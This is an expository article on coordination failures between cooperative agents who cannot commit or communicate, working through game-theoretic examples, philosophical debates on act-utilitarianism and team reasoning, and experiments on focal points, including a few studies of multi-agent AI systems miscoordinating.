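# Coordination failure between cooperative agents who cannot commit or signal

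## How agents with shared aims can fail to match

Miscoordination occurs when agents who would all gain from compatible choices make incompatible ones. It can happen without malice or serious disagreement. For example, two friends who want to dine together might each go to the other's favourite restaurant as a kindness and end up eating alone. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) set puzzles in which people had to match a partner's choice without talking to them. The philosopher David Lewis drew on that work in his 1969 theory of social convention, and engineers now face the same problem wherever machines share a road, a network or a codebase.

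Cooperative agents need not want exactly the same thing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, first applies the term to agents with identical preferences over outcomes, like teammates who win a prize together or not at all. It then extends the term to agents whose interests mostly overlap, as people's usually do. Players on a sports team, for example, all want to win the match, but each would also like to score the winning point. Two people who each want the only prize for themselves are not cooperative in this sense, because their interests are opposed even though they have the same wish.

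### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theorists define a game as any situation in which an agent can do well only by anticipating how other agents will act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of kicking something down a hill. Someone kicking a rock needs to know about mass and slope, but if the target is a person, the kicker has to consider that the person may see the kick coming.

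Each agent, or player, has a strategy, which is a plan for what to do in every situation that may arise. In the games below, a strategy is a choice between two options. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, with higher numbers being better. A payoff table lists the payoffs for every combination of choices. Theorists usually assume that the table is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

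The simplest case comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). Two people want to have dinner together, at either Luigi's or Fabio's, and do not mind which. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. This is a pure coordination problem because their preferences do not conflict. They can still miss each other because there are two equally good places to meet and they may choose different ones.

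An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Both agents going to Luigi's is an equilibrium, since whoever left for Fabio's would eat alone, and both going to Fabio's is another. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) explains that theorists care about equilibria because they are the only predictions that everyone can believe and still rationally fulfil. If everyone believed any other prediction, at least one agent would do something else.

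When a game has a single equilibrium, rational players can work out what to expect. The restaurant game has two equilibria that differ only in name. Either would come about if both diners expected it, but the payoffs give them no reason to expect one over the other. The problem remains even when one equilibrium is better for everyone. Suppose each player gets 10 if they match on one option, 1 if they match on the other, and nothing if they fail to match. Sensible players would surely go for the 10, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, but matching on the 1 is also an equilibrium, and the definition of equilibrium alone gives no reason to rule it out.

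Driving works if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but it can fail when drivers follow different conventions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports a case study in which researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on opposite rules for letting an emergency vehicle through. One learned to pull over to the right, following the American convention, and the other to the left, following what the researchers took to be the Indian convention. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenarios, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the result shows how much damage incompatible conventions do, but not how often they arise.

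If the diners prefer different restaurants, one might get 2 for meeting at Luigi's and 1 for meeting at Fabio's, while the other gets the reverse. Both still get 0 if they miss each other. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to match but prefer different options. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced it in 1957 with a couple choosing between a prize fight and a ballet, hence the dated name. Meeting at either restaurant is still an equilibrium, but one diner now gets less than the other, so each has a reason to hope the other will give in.

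In an anti-coordination game, the players do best by choosing differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a phone call that cuts out, where whoever calls back pays for the call. If one person calls and the other waits, the caller gets 1 and the other gets 2. If both call, they get a busy signal, and both get 0. They also get 0 if both wait. Software agents can have the same problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 18 of 30 agents, running on the same model and starting at the same time, chose the same name for their separate branches of a shared codebase.

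Anti-coordination is very nearly the same game as the battle of the sexes, with the options renamed. A player insists by going for the outcome they like best, and defers by going along with the outcome the other player likes best. Diners with opposite favourites meet when one insists and the other defers. On the phone, waiting is insisting and calling is deferring, and the pair again succeed only if they do different things. Schelling noticed the equivalence in two of his own puzzles, one about naming the same side of a coin and one about leaving an X on exactly one of two sheets of paper. The hard part in both anti-coordination and the battle of the sexes is for two agents in similar positions to end up in different roles.

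### Ana and Ben

In the example used for most of the argument below, Ana and Ben must each pick plan A or plan B. Ana prefers A and Ben prefers B, but both would rather pick the same plan than different ones. Each cell of the payoff table lists Ana's payoff first.

| | Ben picks A (defers) | Ben picks B (insists) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana picks A (insists)** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Ana picks B (defers)** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

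The table differs from the textbook version only in that the two ways of failing to match have different values. If both insist, each is alone but has the plan they like, which is worth 1. If both defer, each is alone with a plan they chose only to please the other, which is worth 0. These values include only what each person gets from the outcome personally, so any concern they have for each other would change them.

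It is an equilibrium for both to choose A or for both to choose B, and either outcome yields 5 in total, the most the pair can get. But Ana's and Ben's positions are mirror images. If they reason alike and nothing outside the table tells them apart, any reasoning that leads Ana to insist will lead Ben to insist too, and the same is true of deferring. Either way they fail to match, because matching requires one to insist and the other to defer.

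Ana and Ben can coordinate by luck. A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing at random with set probabilities, such as a footballer might use to shoot penalties left or right so that the goalkeeper cannot guess the direction. Allowing mixed strategies gives the game one more equilibrium, the only one in which Ana and Ben behave alike.

To find it, let *q* be the probability that Ben insists, and work out what Ana can expect from each of her options:

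- If Ana insists, she gets 3 when Ben defers and 1 when he insists. Her average is 3(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 3 − 2*q*.
- If Ana defers, she gets 0 when Ben defers and 2 when he insists. Her average is 0(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 2*q*.

If one of these is larger, Ana will take the better option every time. She is willing to randomise only when they are equal, which means 3 − 2*q* = 2*q*, and so *q* = 3/4. The same calculation for Ben gives the same answer for Ana, so in this equilibrium each of them insists three times out of four.

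They choose independently, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of each outcome.

| Outcome | Probability | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 3/16 | 5 |
| Both on B | 3/16 | 5 |
| Both insist | 9/16 | 2 |
| Both defer | 1/16 | 0 |

Ana and Ben match 6 times in 16, or 37.5% of the time. Their expected total is (6 × 5 + 9 × 2 + 1 × 0)/16 = 3 out of a possible 5, or 1.5 each. The person who gives way in a successful match gets 2, so each would do better on average by matching every time, even if they were always the one to give way, than by playing this equilibrium.

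Anticipating Ben's choice in the equilibrium earns Ana no more on average than ignoring him and flipping a fair coin. With the coin, she averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 if Ben picks A and (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 if he picks B, so she gets her equilibrium payoff whatever he does. But she cannot count on Ben to flip a coin too. If he expected her to flip one, he would insist every time, because he would average 2 by insisting and only 1 by deferring.

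At equilibrium Ana is indifferent between her options, so she has no positive reason to insist with probability 3/4 rather than any other. That figure is the probability that keeps Ben indifferent, which is an odd thing for Ana to aim at. It is best read as a benchmark for self-interested players who are alike, understand the game fully and have nothing to tell their roles apart. The poor result does not depend on these particular payoffs. In the restaurant version, where a meeting pays 2 and 1 and a miss pays 0, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates that each diner goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They meet only four times in nine, and each expects 2/3, which is again less than the 1 they would get from meeting at the restaurant they like less.

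### Two ways to miss

Ana and Ben can fail to coordinate through mutual insistence, where each holds to their own preferred option, or through mutual deference, where each gives way to the other and neither gets what either wanted. In the self-interested equilibrium, mutual insistence accounts for nine in ten failures.

When players prefer different outcomes, they can fail to match because both insist on their own preference, which is the failure people expect, or because both give way. In Schelling's coin puzzle, the first player gets $3 and the second $2 if both name heads, the amounts are reversed if both name tails, and neither gets anything if they differ. Schelling observed that if every player had gone for the $3, all of them would have scored zero. His puzzle with sheets of paper makes both failures easy to see. One player starts with a sheet marked X and the other with a blank one,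 and each may secretly change their own. If exactly one X remains, its holder gets $3 and the other player gets $2. They get nothing if there are two Xs, because both claimed the larger prize, or two blanks, because both gave it up.

Deferring to someone can involve taking action. When a call drops and both people ring back at once, each is offering to pay for the call, and each gets a busy signal. An observer who saw only their behaviour might think they were both being stubborn.

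Whether it is worse for both agents to insist or for both to defer depends on the payoffs. Myerson describes an island where pairs of rivals meet over some item, and each either claims it or defers. A lone claimant gets 9 and the other gets 0. If both claim, they fight and lose 1 each; if both defer, neither gets anything. The worst outcome here is that both insist, while for Ana and Ben it is that both defer. In the islanders' symmetric equilibrium, each claims with probability 9/10, so they fight 81% of the time and leave the item unclaimed 1% of the time. Each expects a payoff of exactly 0, because the expected losses from fighting cancel the expected gains from claiming alone.

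The match rate alone does not show how a pair fails. Suppose Ana and Ben become more accommodating, and each insists only one time in four. They still match 37.5% of the time, but now they both defer in 9 cases out of 16 and both insist in 1, and the expected total drops from 3 to 2. Repairing an interaction like theirs requires knowing which failure is happening, because advice to be more flexible helps a pair who keep insisting but hurts a pair who keep deferring. Two people who choose independently and with the same probability have the best chance of matching, one half, when each insists half the time.

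### What it means to have no commitment and no signal

Ana and Ben coordinate poorly only because they cannot commit to a choice, send a message or make a first move that the other can see. Lifting any one of these restrictions can change the game.

A commitment is a visible step that removes or penalises an agent's other options before the others choose. In the standard story, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells it, Cortez burned his ships on landing in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat, and made sure the Aztecs saw the fire. Ana could commit by paying a large, non-refundable deposit on plan A in front of Ben. Ben would then get 2 for joining her and 1 for holding out, so he would join her. If Ben never hears of the deposit, he faces the same guess as before, and Ana has only lost the ability to defer to him.

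Ruling out messages removes a useful aid to coordination, because even cheap talk can help. Cheap talk consists of messages, such as "I'm going for A," that are non-binding, unverifiable and have no direct effect on payoffs. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) showed that it can partly coordinate firms considering a market with room for only one of them. In the laboratory, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) found that letting players announce their plans significantly raised the frequency of equilibrium play in a battle of the sexes.

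The third restriction concerns information rather than timing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts two firms' choices of advertising campaign as simultaneous, even if they are made months apart, as long as neither firm knows what the other has decided. Similarly, if Ana chooses on Monday and Ben on Friday, the delay helps them coordinate only if Ben learns Ana's choice before making his own and Ana knew that he would. Ben then matches her choice, and because Ana foresees this, they both choose A.

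In practice these abilities overlap. Schelling imagines two parachutists who have landed apart and must meet, each preferring that the other do the walking. One has a radio that can send but not receive. She announces where she is, adds that she cannot hear any reply, and says that she will wait. Her message works much like a commitment because no counter-proposal can reach her. A designer should look for accidental channels like this one before concluding that two agents are in Ana and Ben's position.

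Agents who cannot communicate can rely only on what they both already know. A focal point is an option that stands out, so that each agent expects the others to choose it. It requires no message at the time of choosing, and people in Schelling's informal trials used focal points to match far more often than they would have by chance. The 37.5% figure assumes that neither plan stands out to Ana and Ben, not even Plan A for coming first in the alphabet.

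### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known story about individually sensible choices with a bad joint result, but it is a poor guide to Ana and Ben. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the police hold two robbers and make each the same offer. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five. If neither confesses, each serves two for stealing the getaway car.

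A prisoner who confesses serves five years instead of ten if the partner confesses, and none instead of two if the partner stays silent. Confessing is better whatever the partner does, so game theorists say it strictly dominates silence. Both prisoners therefore confess and serve five years, when they could have served two. The game has a single equilibrium and neither prisoner doubts what the other will do, so the bad outcome comes from the incentive to confess rather than from uncertainty.

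The abilities Ana and Ben lack would therefore mostly not help the prisoners. If the prisoners can talk and promise each other silence, one who believes the other's promise can walk free by breaking their own. Both know this, so the promises are not credible. If they choose in turn and the second sees what the first did, the second confesses in either case, and the first, foreseeing this, confesses too. Only something that changes the payoffs will help, such as a penalty for breaking the agreement or a binding contract that amounts to one.

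Ana and Ben each need only to be sure of what the other will pick. If Ana is certain that Ben will pick A, she gets 3 by matching him and 0 by not matching him. If she is certain that he will pick B, she gets 2 by matching him and 1 by not matching him. She does better by matching him in both cases, so an agreement between them needs no enforcement once both believe in it.

Their game still involves some temptation. Each would like to be the one who gets 3, and this desire produces all the mutual insistence in the self-interested equilibrium. But the temptation to hold out disappears once either of them knows what the other will do, whereas a prisoner is still tempted to confess even when he knows his partner's choice.

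Goodwill also affects the two games differently. A prisoner who cared about the partner's sentence as much as their own would not confess against a silent partner, because confessing would raise the pair's total sentence from four years to ten. Ana and Ben can care about each other just as much and still not know which of them should give way.

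## What concern for others does to the problem

So far, Ana and Ben's payoffs have covered only what each gets personally. To add concern for the other, suppose each values an outcome at their own payoff plus *a* times the other's. If *a* is 0, they are self-interested; if it is 1, each cares about the other as much as about themselves; and if it is above 1, each puts the other first. We can then find the equilibria again using these new values, but we measure how well the pair do by adding up the original payoffs, because adding up the new values would make a pair look better off just for caring more.

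Goodwill sometimes does not help people coordinate. Two diners who do not mind where they eat each get 1 from meeting, so with goodwill each values a meeting at 1 + *a*. This makes them keener to meet but gives them no more reason to expect each other at Luigi's rather than Fabio's.

In the prisoner's dilemma, goodwill helps but is not always enough. Confessing against a silent partner shortens a robber's sentence by two years and lengthens the partner's by eight, so a robber whose *a* is above 1/4 would rather stay silent. Against a partner who confesses, staying silent adds five years to the robber's sentence and takes five off the partner's, so the robber prefers silence only if *a* is above 1. Between those two values, both staying silent and both confessing are equilibria. This moderate goodwill turns the robbers' dilemma into a coordination problem, because neither would betray a silent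 partner but each has to guess whether the partner will be silent.

### Ana and Ben with goodwill

Ana's values are now as follows, and Ben's are the mirror image.

| | Ben picks A (defers) | Ben picks B (insists) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana picks A (insists)** | 3 + 2*a* | 1 + *a* |
| **Ana picks B (defers)** | 0 | 2 + 3*a* |

However large *a* is, Ana still does best by matching Ben, so both picking A and both picking B are still equilibria. Goodwill rules out neither of them. To find the equilibrium in which the two behave alike, let *q* again be the probability that Ben insists:

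- If Ana insists, she expects (3 + 2*a*)(1 − *q*) + (1 + *a*)*q* = 3 + 2*a* − (2 + *a*)*q*.
- If Ana defers, she expects (2 + 3*a*)*q*.

These are equal when 3 + 2*a* = (4 + 4*a*)*q*, so each insists with probability *q* = (3 + 2*a*)/(4 + 4*a*). The pair match with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), for a total of 5, and both insist with probability *q*², for a total of 2. Their expected total is therefore 10*q* − 8*q*².

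| Concern for the other (*a*) | Chance of insisting | Match | Both insist | Both defer | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 37.5% | 56.3% | 6.3% | 3 |
| 1 | 5/8 | 46.9% | 39.1% | 14.1% | 3.125 |
| 3 | 9/16 | 49.2% | 31.6% | 19.1% | 3.094 |
| Very large | near 1/2 | near 50% | near 25% | near 25% | near 3 |

The total peaks at *a* = 1, where Ana and Ben both value every outcome at its total and so are trying to maximise the same number. No other shared probability of insisting would give a higher total. Yet it gains them only 0.125 of the 2 points they were missing. Above *a* = 1, more concern lowers the total because, although they match slightly more often, more of their failures are the worse kind, in which both defer. The probability that both defer rises from 1/16 to 9/64 at *a* = 1, and then towards 1/4.

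This assumes that Ana and Ben think about what the other will do. If each follows the rule "choose the other's favourite", Ana always picks B, Ben always picks A, and they get 0 every time. Two people who always chose their own favourite would get 2. The rule is a poor expression of concern. If Ana cared only about Ben's payoff and expected him to pick A, she would pick A too, because he gets 2 there with her and 0 alone. The rule works perfectly with a stubborn partner, so someone who tried it only with stubborn partners would never see it fail.

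### Sacrifice on both sides

In O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", Della sells her hair to buy a chain for Jim's watch, and Jim sells the watch to buy combs for Della's hair. The economist John Kay, in an essay of the same name, reads this as a coordination failure. Jim's plan works only if Della keeps her hair, and Della's works only if Jim keeps his watch, but neither can guarantee what the other will do. The couple would have done well if exactly one of them had sold something, so this is an anti-coordination game, and it ends in mutual deference. Either sale would have worked as a commitment if the other person had known of it in time, but they had to hide their presents to keep them a surprise.

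*Modelling Altruistic Behaviour* builds a formal game from O. Henry's short story about a husband and wife who each choose self-sacrifice. It argues more generally that when everyone in a group sacrifices for the others without coordinating, a conventional virtue can become a social vice, with everyone behaving irrationally and then rationalising it. O. Henry's narrator is kinder and calls the couple the wisest of all givers. Both views can be right. If the gesture has value apart from any use of the gifts, that value belongs in the payoffs, and the couple may not have failed. Designers of software agents can rarely count on a gesture having such value.

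Game theorists also model people who act entirely for each other. In a Berge equilibrium, no player's payoff would rise if the *other* players changed their actions. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) describes it as the mirror image of the Nash equilibrium and distinguishes it from altruism in people's preferences, such as the weight *a* above. A Berge player may have selfish preferences but makes every choice in the others' interests.

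*Berge equilibria in n-person 2-strategy games* (2019) explains that the Berge equilibria of a two-player game are the Nash equilibria of the same game with the players' payoffs swapped. For the two robbers, silence is always better for the partner, so the only Berge equilibrium is for both to stay silent. Without randomising, Ana and Ben have the same two equilibria as before. If both pick A, Ben would cut Ana's payoff from 3 to 1 by switching to B, and Ana would cut Ben's from 2 to 0. If both pick B, the same holds with the names reversed. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each insists half the time, which the table approaches as *a* grows. Acting wholly for each other therefore solves the prisoner's dilemma, but Ana and Ben still have to coordinate on A or B.

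Jim and Della do not even reach a Berge equilibrium. Once Jim has sold his watch to buy Della combs, a chain is no use to him, and she would do more for him by keeping her hair so that she can wear them. They fail because each acts on a wrong belief about the other.

With three players, it can be impossible for everyone to do what is best for everyone else (a Berge equilibrium). *Example of a finite game with no Berge equilibria at all* (2018) constructs a three-player game where this happens. In a simpler case, Cara must pick A or B, Ana gains only if Cara picks A, and Ben gains only if she picks B. Cara cannot do what is best for both, and tossing a coin is not the best she can do for either. Two-player games with finitely many options always have at least one Berge equilibrium if players can randomise.

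### How kindness can create a bad equilibrium

Goodwill can also do harm where selfish people would have no difficulty. Suppose two colleagues share an old program, and each could switch to a new one. The new program is worth 3 to anyone who uses it, whatever the other does. The old one is worth 2 to each if both use it, and nothing to someone who uses it alone.

| | Other switches | Other stays |
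|---|---|---|
| **One switches** | 3, 3 | 3, 0 |
| **One stays** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Self-interested colleagues both switch, for a total of 6, because switching gives each of them 3 whatever the other does, while staying gives 2 or 0. If one switches while the other stays, the switcher gains 1 and the other loses 2. Someone who cares about the other enough that their weight on the other's payoff, *a*, is above 1/2 will therefore stay if they expect the other to stay. When this is true of both colleagues, both staying is also an equilibrium, with a total of only 4. Each keeps using the program for the other's sake, although both would like to drop it.

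With full concern for each other, the colleagues have identical aims and two ways to match. Both switching is still an equilibrium, and it is still better for everybody than the other. Game theorists call the standard form of this problem the Hi-Lo game. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about why well-meaning agents should be expected to solve it, even though it looks like the easiest possible coordination problem.

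### Whiff and Poof

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), the philosopher Donald Regan imagined two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button to push or leave alone. Neither can influence the other's choice. The payoffs measure each outcome's value for the world as a whole, so the agents have no separate interests to reconcile.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
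| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Act-utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have had better consequences in the circumstances. Whiff's circumstances include what Poof does. If neither pushes, Whiff could only have lowered the result from 6 to 0 by pushing, so Whiff acted rightly, and so did Poof. Both have satisfied the theory, yet the result is 4 points worse than it could have been. They also both act rightly if both push. Regan calls the theory indeterminate because agents who produce the best joint result always satisfy it, but agents who produce an inferior one sometimes do too.

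He wanted an "adaptable" theory, meaning that however many people satisfy it, they always produce the best result they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He proved that no theory can be adaptable if satisfying it depends only on which act an agent performs. The button case shows why. If Poof is not going to push, Whiff can get the best available result only by not pushing, so any such theory must count not pushing as right. The same is true of Poof. When neither pushes, both therefore satisfy the theory, and the result is 6.

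### Can act-utilitarians expect the best of each other?

Regan agrees that Whiff and Poof would obviously both push, but points out that the act-utilitarian principle is not what makes it obvious. Whiff's best choice depends on what Whiff should believe about Poof. If Poof pushes with probability *p*, Whiff can expect 10*p* from pushing and 6(1 − *p*) from not pushing, so pushing is better whenever *p* is above 3/8. An act-utilitarian who has no idea what Poof will do, and treats the two options as equally likely, will therefore push. If Poof reasons in the same way, they both push and get 10.

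This trick works only for some payoffs. Regan changes one of them, so that the result is 5 rather than 0 if Whiff pushes and Poof does not. If each treats the other's options as equally likely, Whiff expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so Whiff pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so Poof does not push. They end up with 5, although both wanted the 10 they would have got if both had pushed.

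In larger groups, assuming even odds can lead everyone to the worse equilibrium. In *Doing Our “Best”?*, Hayward imagines altruistic graduates who can either give to charity or campaign for a political reform. The reform would do more good, but only if many of them join the campaign. If it needed ten people, someone who gave each of the other nine an even chance of joining would put the chance that they all join at 1 in 512. All ten would then reasonably give to charity, and the campaign would fail as each expected.

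The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that Whiff and Poof's case was a puzzle only for theorists, not a problem in practice. *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988) distinguishes what would be right if the agent knew all the facts from what is right on the evidence. In his example, ten trapped miners are equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none otherwise, closing another does the reverse, and closing a third saves nine wherever they are. The agent should close the third, even though it is certain not to be the best choice in hindsight. Agents should be guided by expected value, and on the evidence Whiff and Poof should each predict that the other will aim for 10.

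That prediction might seem circular, since Poof will aim for 10 only if Poof predicts that Whiff will. Parfit answers that a single best outcome stands out as the one to aim for, and that selfish people would find it just as easily. This seems right about most real pairs, but it relies on what the agents notice and expect of each other, not on their wish to do good. Parfit accepts that the prediction can fail. If a credible joker told each of them that the other would not push, act-utilitarianism would lead them to 6, though Parfit blames the joker, not the theory.

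Whiff and Poof might also agree to push, if they could talk. Regan replies that the agreement would leave the same two equilibria in place, since each should keep it if the other will and break it if the other won't. It helps only if it changes what each expects the other to do. J. L. Mackie, who defended the act-utilitarians, imagines avoiding a collision on the pavement by calling out "Go to your left!" Regan answers that this works only where people already use words to communicate, and that elsewhere the call would be just a noise. His point is about what act-utilitarianism can guarantee, and he does not deny that agreements usually work among people who are used to keeping them.

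### Asking what "we" should do

Whiff could ask what the two of them should do and then do Whiff's part, instead of asking what to do given the other's choice. Game theorists call this team reasoning, and the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden helped develop it. With 10 against 6, the best combination is for both to push, so each team reasoner pushes without first predicting what the other will do.

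Team reasoning can fail when a partner reasons differently. If Whiff pushes for the team but Poof does not push, the result is 0 instead of 6. Hayward calls this a higher-order coordination problem, because following team reasons is best only if enough others follow them too. He concludes that there are two kinds of moral reason, one based on what a group can achieve and the other on what an individual can achieve given how everyone else is likely to behave, and that neither always takes priority. In his view, the two support the same action only when social norms make people cooperate by default in known situations, so that each can predict that the others will. A designer who gives one agent the habit of team reasoning therefore gains little unless its partners have the habit too and the agent has grounds to think so.

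Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, builds that condition into the procedure. Each agent should:

1. be ready to take part in a joint effort;
2. identify the others who are willing and able to take part;
3. work out what everyone else will do;
4. find the best plan for the participants, given what the rest will do;
5. carry out their own part of it.

If Poof is willing and understands the situation, both push. If Poof is selfish or confused and will not push, Whiff drops Poof from the group and gets 6 by not pushing. The theory can adapt in this way because it requires a way of deciding as well as an act. If Whiff and Poof both fail to push because each wrongly believes the other is not participating, they have not satisfied the theory.

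Regan's theory requires agents to know a lot about each other. Whiff has to know whether Poof is willing to cooperate, whether Poof knows that Whiff is willing, and so on. In the full procedure, agents repeatedly check each other for mistakes and drop anyone who has made one. Regan accepts that nobody could do this in practice and offers a shortcut in which agents judge who is willing, find the best plan for that group and act on it. He also concedes that the theory cannot fully explain how its followers all manage to satisfy it together. Agents who cannot signal have to find the best plan using only what they knew beforehand.

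Several later philosophers proposed a smaller change, which keeps act-utilitarianism but also faults people for being uncooperative. Suppose two voters both back the worse of two candidates, and a split vote would be worse still. Neither could have improved the result alone, but each would have voted the same way even if the other had switched. Michael Zimmerman calls this intransigence a moral failing. *Evaluating the Uncooperativeness Solution to the Mismatch Problem* responds with a case in which a faulty pair of voting machines cannot accept a split vote. Each voter would have backed the better candidate if the other had, but because both back the worse one, neither can switch. The worse candidate still wins, although neither voter is intransigent. The machines are far-fetched, but agents who cooperate only once others do can get stuck in a similar way because none of them goes first.

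### Two equally good outcomes

Now suppose that Whiff and Poof get 10 if both push or neither does, and still get 0 if only one pushes. Assuming even odds that the other will push no longer helps, because pushing and not pushing both have an expected value of 5. Through team reasoning, they can conclude that they should do the same thing, but they can't determine whether to push. Regan puts their chance of success at 50% unless some custom or cue favours one option, and Parfit agrees that without one, success would be mere luck. In the full version of co-operative utilitarianism, the participants each pick a plan, check whether the others picked the same one, and try again if not. But agents who cannot see each other's picks cannot make that check.

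Ana and Ben are in this position as soon as each cares about the other's payoff as much as their own. Both picking A and both picking B yield a total of 5, so "What should we do?" has two equally good answers. They no longer mind who gets the 3, and they can't use their concern for each other to choose between A and B.

The expected loss from guessing rises quickly with the number of agents. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, studies agents who choose whatever would be best if everyone chose it. When several options are equally good, these agents can still fail to choose the same one. If *k* agents each pick at random among *r* such options, they all match with probability 1/*r*^(*k* − 1). If only a full match is worth anything, two agents with two options get on average half of what a match would give them, and three agents with three options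 get a ninth.

If nothing distinguishes the options or the agents, the best the agents can do is randomise, both using the same odds, chosen to give the highest average payoff. Regan illustrates this with buttons that yield 4 if exactly one agent pushes, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does. If both push, they get 3, but if each pushes with probability 4/5, they average 3.2. J. J. C. Smart had recommended such randomising to act-utilitarians, but Regan noticed that act-utilitarianism does not require it, because once Whiff uses those odds, Poof can expect 3.2 from either choice. For Ana and Ben, the best shared odds are a 5/8 chance of insisting, which full concern already led them to use. This gives an average of 3.125 out of 5.

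## Relying on an option that stands out

Agents can often do better than randomising, because real options usually differ in ways that a payoff table leaves out, such as their names, positions and histories. Schelling asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not talk beforehand. Any time and place would do as long as both chose it, but the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. People knew the station as a meeting place, so each student could expect the stranger to think of it too, even though a library or a bar would have worked just as well.

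Schelling argued that people who know they are trying to coordinate with each other can often do so by looking for a clue that both will notice and interpret in the same way. In his coin puzzle, where the first player prefers heads and the second tails, 16 of 22 first players and 15 of 22 second players named heads. A randomly chosen first and second player would match 58% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected from tossing coins. The clue helped much more when there were more possible answers. When three people had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order, 33 of 40 wrote ABC. Three people drawn at random from that group would all write ABC about 55% of the time, whereas three people choosing orders at random would agree about 3% of the time.

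Different people may notice different clues. The American Economic Association points out in an article on focal points that Grand Central might not occur as a meeting place to New Yorkers who live in other parts of the city or never take the trains that stop there.

### Guessing what others find salient, or looking for a rule

Economists have two main explanations of how people find focal points. One is level-k reasoning. A level-0 player picks whatever appeals to them, without thinking about their partner. A level-1 player assumes their partner is level-0 and chooses the best reply, a level-2 player assumes their partner is level-1, and so on. If both players care only about matching, the best reply is always to copy the choice they expect from their partner. So if players think a level-0 partner would say "Paris", everyone at a higher level says "Paris" too.

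The other explanation is team reasoning, in which each player looks for a rule that would make their choices match if both followed it. One such rule is "choose the odd one out", which can lead both players to an option that neither likes nor expects the other to like.

Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden compared picking with coordinating in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). They gave people prompts such as "Name any flower." Some could answer however they liked, while others had to give the same answer as a partner they could not talk to. Geurts (2015) describes this as the difference between what is salient for me and what is salient for us. Someone who loves orchids can name them in the first condition, but in the second does better to name a flower the partner is likely to name. Participants matched more often when they were trying to match. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden also developed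 a third task, in which people pick an option and then earn money for guessing what someone else picked.

Comparing what people choose when they pick an option, guess a partner's pick and try to match a partner helps to separate the explanations. People who coordinate by level-k reasoning should choose much the same options when matching as when guessing, while team reasoning may lead them to choose something else. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) ran all three tasks in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Wang (2024) explains in the lecture slides *Coordination* that a player offered Bern, Barbados, Honolulu and Florida might pick Florida, guess that others would pick it, and still choose Bern, the odd one out, in order to match. In 12 of 14 such games, the odd one out was the most common choice when people were trying to match, at around 60%, and they chose it more often than when picking or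 guessing.

The Dutch and English players behaved differently. When the options were Mannheim and four capital cities, 17% of the Dutch players guessed that a partner would pick Mannheim, but 44% chose it when trying to match. The English players had Calais and four capitals, and they concentrated on Paris both when guessing (51%) and when trying to match (61%).

The overall scores show a similar contrast. Bardsley and colleagues divided the chance that two random players match by the chance of a match if one of them had chosen blindly, so a score of 1 means no coordination. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the averages. In Amsterdam, people scored 1.12 when picking, 1.27 when guessing and 1.85 when coordinating, so most of the gain came from doing something other than guessing. In Nottingham, the scores were 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18,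 and guessing accounted for most of the gain. Participants in the two cities answered different questions, so the contrast may come from the options as much as the people. Either way, a designer cannot assume that all agents will find a focal point in the same way.

### When only one option stands out

Suppose two people must choose the same one of four circles. All are the same size, but three are blue and one is red. The blue circles are indistinguishable, so neither person can expect the other to choose a particular blue one. Both should choose the red circle because it is the only one of its color.

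If one of the blue circles is made larger, the red circle is still the only one of its colour, but the large circle is now the only one of its size. Both people can rule out the two small blue circles, which remain interchangeable, but choosing by colour and choosing by size lead to different circles. If each person independently goes by colour with probability *r*, and otherwise by size, they match with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)². That is 68% if *r* is 0.8 and 50% if *r* is 0.5. If one always goes by colour and the other always by size, they never match, however sure each of them is. Enlarging the red circle instead would avoid the problem, because both rules would lead to it.

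Aharon and colleagues make the same point formally by grouping options into classes whose members are equally salient. If only one class has a single member, that member can be a focal point even for players who otherwise disagree about what stands out. If several classes have only one member each, the players must also agree on which of those members stands out most.

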